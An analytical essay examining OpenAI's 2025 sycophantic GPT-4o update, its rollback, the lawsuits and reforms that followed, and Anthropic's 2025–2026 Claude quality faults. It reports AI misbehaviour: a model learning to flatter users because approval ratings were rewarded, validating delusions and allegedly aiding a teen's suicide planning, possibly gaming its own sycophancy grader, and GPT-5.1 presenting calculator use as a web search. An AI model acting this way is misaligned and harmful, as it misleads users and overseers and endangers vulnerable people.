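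*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised users and prolonged conversations too readily.

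The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but OpenAI would then have had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

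OpenAI trusted good test results over the doubts of a few experts, which Willison considered the biggest mistake. A company can't hold back every update that makes a colleague uneasy, but OpenAI could have delayed this one for a few days while somebody worked out what felt wrong. Nothing in either account suggests that the update was urgent.

### How approval got into the training

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of giving a good answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such a model can exploit quirks in the people who judge its replies, so that the replies look better without improving. OpenAI found that the April version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal and was told the idea had potential.

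The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its updates. The model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and each has a weight. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

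Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs give the honest reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs have a share w of the total weight, the flattering reply wins when:

0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w > 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

The flattering reply wins whenever w is above 0.25. At a weight of 0.2 the honest reply still wins, so an engineer who tested the new signal alone would see no problem. Suppose a separate change lowers the main signal's score for the honest reply from 0.8 to 0.75. That change is also harmless alone, since the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.75 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering reply wins at any weight above about 0.14, including 0.2.

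OpenAI suspects that the update's changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data combined to make ChatGPT more flattering, though each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The company also saw ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

In the A/B test, OpenAI then judged the new version largely by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, user preferences and usage. It had just trained the model to attract that kind of approval, so a good result was almost guaranteed. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer, because sample-size calculations for rare harms assume that engineers are counting the harm itself, and OpenAI was counting signs of approval that rose along with the harm.

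With a guardrail metric for flattery, OpenAI would probably have caught the fault with very few users, because the flattery was common. If a grader had marked 5% of the old version's replies as sycophantic and 7% of the new version's, OpenAI would have needed only about 2,200 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

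### From rollout to rollback

| When (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback, and concludes by Sunday that something is wrong |
| Late Sunday 27 April | Engineers change the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
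| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and between one and two more to reverse the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident. OpenAI had expanded the update from a small test to all of them in about a day. If it had kept the update to 5% of users over the weekend, closer to 25 million weekly users would have been exposed.

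A smaller release would also have produced fewer complaints, and complaints revealed the fault. Users objected right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. A twentieth as many objections would probably still have been noticeable, but only if someone was reading them. The people in the A/B test had used the same version, and either they did not complain or OpenAI did not hear them. The test recorded clicks and visits, so it gave users who found the praise creepy no way to explain why.

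No automatic trigger based on the measurements OpenAI had could have stopped the release, because replies were arriving normally, approval was up and people were returning more often. A trigger set to reverse any fall in approval would have favored keeping the faulty version, since moving users back to the old model might have lowered approval.

Changing the system prompt was the quick part of the repair because engineers could do it without moving users to another model, but it only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's tests, explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's behaviour less than training does.

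The full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults, but the company gives no further detail. It had to send hundreds of millions of people's requests to machines running the old model. If it had already switched most of its machines to the new model, it would have had to switch them back in batches. Moving slowly may be justified, since Cloudflare's customers overloaded its login page when they all returned at once. A gradual rollout would also have made the rollback easier by leaving most machines on the old version.

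### What OpenAI went back to

OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left a milder form of the fault. GPT-4o stayed the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback finished. OpenAI adjusted the remaining version's system prompt. It could also have offered the older, less flattering model to everyone and kept GG for people who chose it for coding, though that would have meant running both.

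A canary release is bad at catching this kind of drift, because engineers compare each new version only with the one before it. If each of five updates made a model 10% more flattering, each comparison would show only a 10% rise, but the fifth version would be 61% more flattering than the original (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Engineers can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, at least on stored conversations.

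### The harms and the lawsuits

OpenAI had some warning before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At that time, the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

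Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters can't find every case, and some of these people might have become ill anyway, so the count doesn't give a rate. After GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Without a matching figure from before the April update, nobody can calculate how many extra cases the update caused.

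Several of the best-known cases began before the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. His parents allege in their lawsuit that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. In a public statement, OpenAI said that the parents' complaint quoted selected parts of his chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

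Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o assured a man he was Jesus Christ and didn't refer him to a crisis line when he asked it for help on 28 March 2025. Another of the group's clients, Allan Brooks, alleges that he used earlier versions for months without trouble until the more sycophantic GPT-4o changed how the chatbot behaved (Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*). One man's before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about a product, but if courts accept these accounts, the fault began before the April update and lasted longer than four days.

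State governments have made similar claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and argues that it is especially dangerous for adolescents. Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave the original GPT-4o only a week of safety evaluation in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time (Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). In June 2026 a group of states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable people to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

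Florida's lawyers quote OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. This could discourage other companies from explaining their faults as openly. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

### Which reforms OpenAI carried out

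By late 2026, OpenAI had carried out several of the promises it made in its two statements. Others were hard to check from outside the company.

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI scored GPT-5 for it before release |
| Improve A/B tests | Early A/B tests of GPT-5 measured sycophancy |
| Extend testing to other behaviour | New tests for emotional reliance in October 2025, and replays of real conversations by June 2026 |
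| Let users choose a personality | Available by November 2025 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Published scores, but no published pass mark for sycophancy in GPT-5's report |
| Give expert spot checks more weight | Outsiders can't see these decisions |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Unclear. The GPT-5.6 preview went to partners that OpenAI picked |
| Announce changes and their limitations | Mixed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025 |

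The clearest progress is in measuring sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a grader score replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had lacked this metric in April. But if the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to produce replies that the grader scored well, much as the April version had learned to produce replies that users liked.

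In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of what the company wanted, and introduces tests for emotional reliance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more ambitious method. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it and replaces the old model's reply with one written by the new model. Software then searches the new replies for bad behaviour and estimates how often it will occur after release. This is close to the shadow deployment that web companies use.

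OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. Across the models studied, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 might be forecast at 15, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that, among behaviours whose frequency changed substantially with GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. OpenAI reports that the method would also have revealed an unexpected fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

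Replays like these would very likely have exposed the April update if someone had set the software to look for flattery. They are less suited to detecting the harms in the lawsuits. OpenAI simulates one reply at a time, so it can't see how a person changes over weeks of conversation with the new model. It also doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just under that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times daily.

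OpenAI's commercial incentives hadn't changed. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley declared a "Code Orange" (unrelated to Cloudflare's programme) and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In April, HH had done better on return visits. A company can reasonably want people to find its product worth returning to, but it needs a separate measurement to distinguish usefulness from dependence.

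### The switch to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no transition period, and accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. OpenAI was still moving accounts over the next day, so the rollout was staged in a sense, but it gave users no time to compare the old models with the new one.

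Complaints began within hours, and some were about a technical fault rather than GPT-5's personality. The software that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower, more capable one was broken for much of launch day. As a result, Altman wrote in a message reproduced by Willison (2025), GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". In the same message he promised to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore decided to bring the old model back before it could learn how many complaints would stop once the fault was fixed.

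By 12 August, OpenAI had made GPT-4o available by default again to all paying ChatGPT users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. He told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). The reversal was presumably easier because OpenAI had never stopped running GPT-4o for outside developers.

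Altman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). The company had trusted users' approval too much in April, and less than four months later it was surprised when users objected to losing a model that many of them liked.

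### Reliance or a poor measure of harm

People may have protested because they had come to rely on GPT-4o and OpenAI took it away without asking them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts written on X between 6 and 14 August under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described GPT-4o as part of the writer's work, about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it, and some did both. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Lai found that many people objected above all to having no choice. Keeping both models available for a few months would have addressed that objection, whatever people thought of GPT-5.

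Taking a chatbot away can also be harmful. Willison relayed professor Casey Fiesler's point that someone who already relies on a model for life advice may suffer if it changes overnight. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people deserve at least several months to switch models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI later accepted part of this argument, saying it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth.

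The other reading is that the protest showed how strongly some people felt but gave little evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Others surely felt the same way without posting. But people who were better off with GPT-5 had little reason to post, and some, such as those whose delusions it did not encourage, couldn't have known they were better off.

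Users' attachment to a model could itself be a result of the model's fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned may lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the most harmful version of a chatbot could also be the one its users defend most strongly. But a company could misuse this argument to dismiss any complaint from people who like a product, even one about lost work, like that of the business owner in Lai's study.

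Most of the evidence suggests that GPT-5 was the safer model for vulnerable people. OpenAI reported less sycophancy in GPT-5, and psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-safety group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. It also did somewhat worse than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI judged the sexual content to be of low severity.

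Both readings can be right, because users' reliance on the old model is a good reason to give notice and keep it running for a while, but isn't evidence that it is safe. In April the people who complained had noticed the flattery and found it absurd, so they were probably not the people it endangered most. In August the complaints came from people who missed the old model. OpenAI responded within days both times. The first response made ChatGPT safer, but the second may have made it more dangerous for some subscribers.

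OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o for a fixed period and sent conversations with signs of a crisis to GPT-5. Users might have resented the rerouting too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the Keep4o movement by subject. It treats OpenAI's rerouting of conversations and other safety measures as one theme of the controversy, separate from complaints about notice and the readiness of replacements.

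GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. This was better than in August, when users had no warning, but well short of the months of notice that Platformer had recommended. People protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

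OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models were warmer and had more settings for adjusting their personality. The 0.1% probably understates demand, because people on the free plan had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI did not publish how often the remaining users' conversations showed signs of delusion or dependence, compared with those of similar people on the newer models. That comparison would have mattered more for safety than the share of users who chose GPT-4o.

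## Anthropic's two periods of degraded Claude quality, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's flattering update did well in testing because users liked it, but the six faults that Anthropic released in August 2025 and in March and April 2026 had no such appeal. They made Claude write worse code, forget what it was doing or put Thai characters into English answers, and customers complained. The faults still got past Anthropic's tests and, in 2025, its canary releases, and five of them lasted more than a week.

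The dates below come from Anthropic's own accounts, *A postmortem of three recent issues* for 2025 and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* for 2026.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus 4 and 4.1), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3 and 8 days |
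| Compiler bug in choosing words | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 days |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Caching bug that dropped earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Some of these dates are uncertain by a day. For example, Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the start of the compiler bug, and its public notices at the time, *Model output quality* (2025), give 5 September as the end. The fix for requests sent to the wrong servers took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud, and longer to reach Amazon's.

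### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them. Each kind needs its own adjustments, so a faulty change can affect only some models on some machines.

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of ordinary requests to Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model. These requests went by mistake to servers set up for a coming version of the model that could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and they got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to *load balancing*, the way a service shares out requests among its servers. The change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

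Exposure to the fault grew twentyfold in two days, before Anthropic knew the fault existed. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with a traffic change that looked ordinary. Engineers who want to limit exposure have to treat changes to traffic as releases too.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the Google chips. Claude occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors.

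The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing at random among the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its software on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they released a proper fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which affected a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

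The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution. The company later replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic could have gone further with that precaution. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a company notice that Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, until a rollback early on 28 August. Sonnet 4's output stayed corrupted until 2 September. Similarly, Anthropic reversed the compiler change on Haiku 3.5 eight days before reversing it on Opus 3, where user reports had alerted it to the problem. When a rollback fixes one model, it would be safer to reverse the same change on every model at once and restore it where it proves harmless.

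### How sticky routing concentrated the harm

A fault that affects a small share of requests, such as 0.8%, can still reach many users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Coding sessions involve many requests, so each user has many chances to encounter a rare fault.

Some users fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that handled a request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests and 0.8% of all the requests go to the wrong servers, producing 800 bad replies. If each request were routed independently at random, about 550 people would get at least one bad reply, and almost none would get more than three. If the routing were perfectly sticky, 8 people would get 100 bad replies each and the rest would get none.

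The pattern was somewhere in between, which helps explain why the complaints seemed contradictory. Some customers insisted that Claude had become useless, while others doing similar work on the same day found nothing wrong.

Either pattern would barely change an average over all requests. Suppose Claude normally solves 70% of a set of tasks, but only 60% when it runs on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests went to those servers, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and engineers would need about 5 million tasks in each group to detect that reliably. If they recorded which server answered each request and compared the two kinds directly, they would need about 350 tasks from each. Google's advice to label every request with the version that handled it also applies to servers that are supposed to be running the same version. Measuring quality for the worst-served 1% of users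 would also have helped.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The faults in the spring of 2026 were in Claude Code and related products built around Anthropic's models, while the models themselves were working as before. All three changes were meant to make Claude faster or less wordy.

Claude reasons before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default in Claude Code to high. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared to freeze, so on 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind the loss in intelligence.

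Anthropic told users about the change in a pop-up message, and later added notices and a more visible control so that people could switch back. Most stayed on medium, but many people never change a default setting, so this was weak evidence that they were content. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had learned of the new setting only after the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and had lost perhaps a day as a result. On 7 April the company restored the higher setting and called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

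The caching bug came from an attempt to save money and time when users returned to old sessions. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with each new message, and Anthropic keeps a processed copy, or cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text, but discards it after a period of inactivity. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a user returning to a session of 900,000 tokens could use a significant part of their usage allowance on one message. Engineers therefore decided that Claude Code would shorten the text by dropping Claude's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

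From 26 March it dropped the reasoning once and then again with every later message in the session. Claude could still see the edits it had made but not its reasons for making them, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The constant deletions also prevented Anthropic from reusing the cache, which probably explains why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A guardrail metric that counted cache failures per session might have revealed the bug within a day or two, even though no available measure of Claude's intelligence did.

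On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. While investigating the other complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a method called *ablation*. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

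At least one of the three faults was active on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. On 12 of those days, customers could have been affected by both the lower effort setting and the caching bug.

### Why Anthropic didn't find them sooner

In 2025 Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try out changes by hand, and released to canary groups first. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not pick up the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the finished program would miss mistakes that a developer saw Claude make and repair.

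Small drops in quality are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose one version of Claude solves 70% of a set of programming tasks and another solves 67%. With 500 tasks for each version, the gap would typically vary by about 3 points through chance. Engineers would need about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but engineers who rely on a modest set of tests can easily miss that a prompt makes the product worse for everyone.

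Overlapping changes made the complaints hard to interpret. In both periods, each fault affected different customers at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic released the length limit on the same day as a new model, so a customer who disliked the results could blame either. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 received the new prompt without the new model, so they would have been a useful comparison.

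Releasing to employees first works as a canary only if they run the same software the public will, and many Anthropic employees were running a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff had all missed the bug. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

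Privacy rules slowed the investigation in 2025 because they restrict when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers often couldn't see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. These rules protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude, and faster repairs would not justify weakening them. Software can check for some faults without anyone reading the conversations. It could count Thai characters in replies to English questions, for instance, and Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. A drop in the quality of reasoning is much harder to detect that way.

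That left user complaints, which are a poor signal when a fault is small. People often say that a chatbot has got worse, and Willison noted in August 2025 that they often turn out to be wrong. One possible reason, described in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), is that users get used to what once seemed magical and start to notice the flaws. In both years Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from the usual complaints. Specific reports, such as a Thai greeting appearing in the middle of code, are more useful because users are unlikely to have imagined them.

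### An AMD engineer's evidence

Most people who complained in 2026 had only their impressions as evidence, but Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had records. Her report, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before changing code to editing straight away. The shift began in late February and early March, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Claw Times, repeating figures from The Register, reports that Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before each edit to reading it twice. Her team also had a script that detected when Claude stopped too early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission. It detected no cases before 8 March, then about ten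 a day until the end of the month.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for her care but disputed part of her analysis. Since February, Claude Code had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning by default, so the stored transcripts no longer contained it, and anyone analysing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He acknowledged two real changes. On 9 February Opus 4.6 had begun adjusting how long it reasoned, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. He wrote that Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully.

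His objection weakens Laurenzo's estimates of how deeply Claude was reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files before each edit, because file reads appear in the logs whether or not the reasoning does. Her evidence is still limited, because it comes from one team's work with no control group, and the tasks may have become harder. Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Issue* also pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had written her report from its own session logs, although she no longer trusted it with complex work.

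The report was still the best evidence outsiders had. The script's alarms began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort, which is consistent with that change having contributed. The decline in late February came too early to have been caused by any of the three faults Anthropic later described, so adaptive thinking or something in the team's own work may have contributed.

Cherny's later exchanges make adaptive thinking a more likely cause. He asked dissatisfied users to submit their sessions so his team could check whether the results were "within variance". He reported reading five transcripts from one user, whose sessions were all set to high effort. Claude was right when it had reasoned deeply, he said, but it had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while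 the team investigated. The post-mortem, published on 23 April, doesn't mention this problem.

Those five transcripts also show how users can get around the privacy limit by volunteering their sessions. Once the user had submitted them, an engineer could read them and find a pattern. But few customers could have produced as much evidence as Laurenzo did. A commenter who claimed to have written the report noted that Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting. By the time most people suspected a decline in March, they had no February logs for comparison.

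### The company's answers to its customers

Anthropic lost some of its customers' trust because of the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit" and said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Willison (2026), who had generally been sceptical of such complaints, wrote after the post-mortem that these were based on real problems with the software around the models.

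Many customers suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to conserve computing power because it was running short. The suspicion was reasonable, since lower effort, discarded reasoning and shorter answers all reduce computation. These changes also reduce waiting, which is the reason Anthropic gave. The company denied that a shortage had influenced the changes, although it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The public evidence isn't enough to determine Anthropic's motive.

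Outside measurements of the decline varied widely. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two companies measured different things, and neither result is directly comparable to Anthropic's 3%, which concerns only the length limit.

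On 23 April Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits. This compensated people whose allowance had run out too quickly, but it did not fix the weaker code Claude had written in March. InfoQ quotes a user who worried most about automated work, where a drop in quality may go unnoticed for several tasks.

### What Anthropic promised, and what happened next

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. These measures may have helped. In 2026 Anthropic immediately confirmed that its servers and API were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to find that the servers were at fault. But the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, and tests that sent questions straight to the model would not have caught a fault triggered by leaving a coding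 session idle for an hour.

The promises of April 2026 were aimed at the product itself:

- More employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Engineers would run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to the system prompt, and continue testing the effect of each line.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent would get a soak period, more tests and a gradual rollout.
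- The software that reviews code would see more of the surrounding code. Given that context, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug in a later trial, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

Testing each line of a 50-line prompt would take about 190,000 trials, at 3,800 per line. Testing lines one at a time can also miss harmful lines whose effects overlap. If two instructions both require brevity, removing either one may change little because the other still applies. This matters because Anthropic found that the length limit had caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

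The promise of soak periods depends on someone recognising in advance that a change is risky. Lowering the effort setting would clearly qualify, but the caching change was meant simply to improve efficiency, and a hurried engineer might well have exempted it.

In July 2026, Willison reported that the Claude Code team gave new features to employees first and released only those that employees kept using. That should weed out features nobody wants, but continued use is a weak test of quality, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o.

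In August Anthropic's engineers made more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to speed up the claude.ai website and its desktop app. They put risky changes behind nearly 200 feature flags and released the riskiest to employees first. None of the changes needed a rollback or caused an incident that customers noticed, according to *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Pogorelec, 2026). By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a true rate of such problems of up to 1 in 1,000 changes. This is a good record, since the faults in March also began as attempts to save time. But most of the work was on page loading and response times, which computers can measure exactly.

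*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a release process with feature flags, staff use before public release, and a "latest" version that some customers receive before the stable one. Between June and September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, engineers would still have reversed 20% more changes. The share also counts only faults that somebody noticed, so the lower effort setting would have counted as a success for its first 34 days.

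Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code and does most of the reviewing. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that a reviewer from the same model family may share the writer's blind spots. In paddo's own work, outside models reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found serious bugs in 29. That is a small sample from one developer, and a fresh review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. The objection is still a good reason to try a different model on the riskiest changes.

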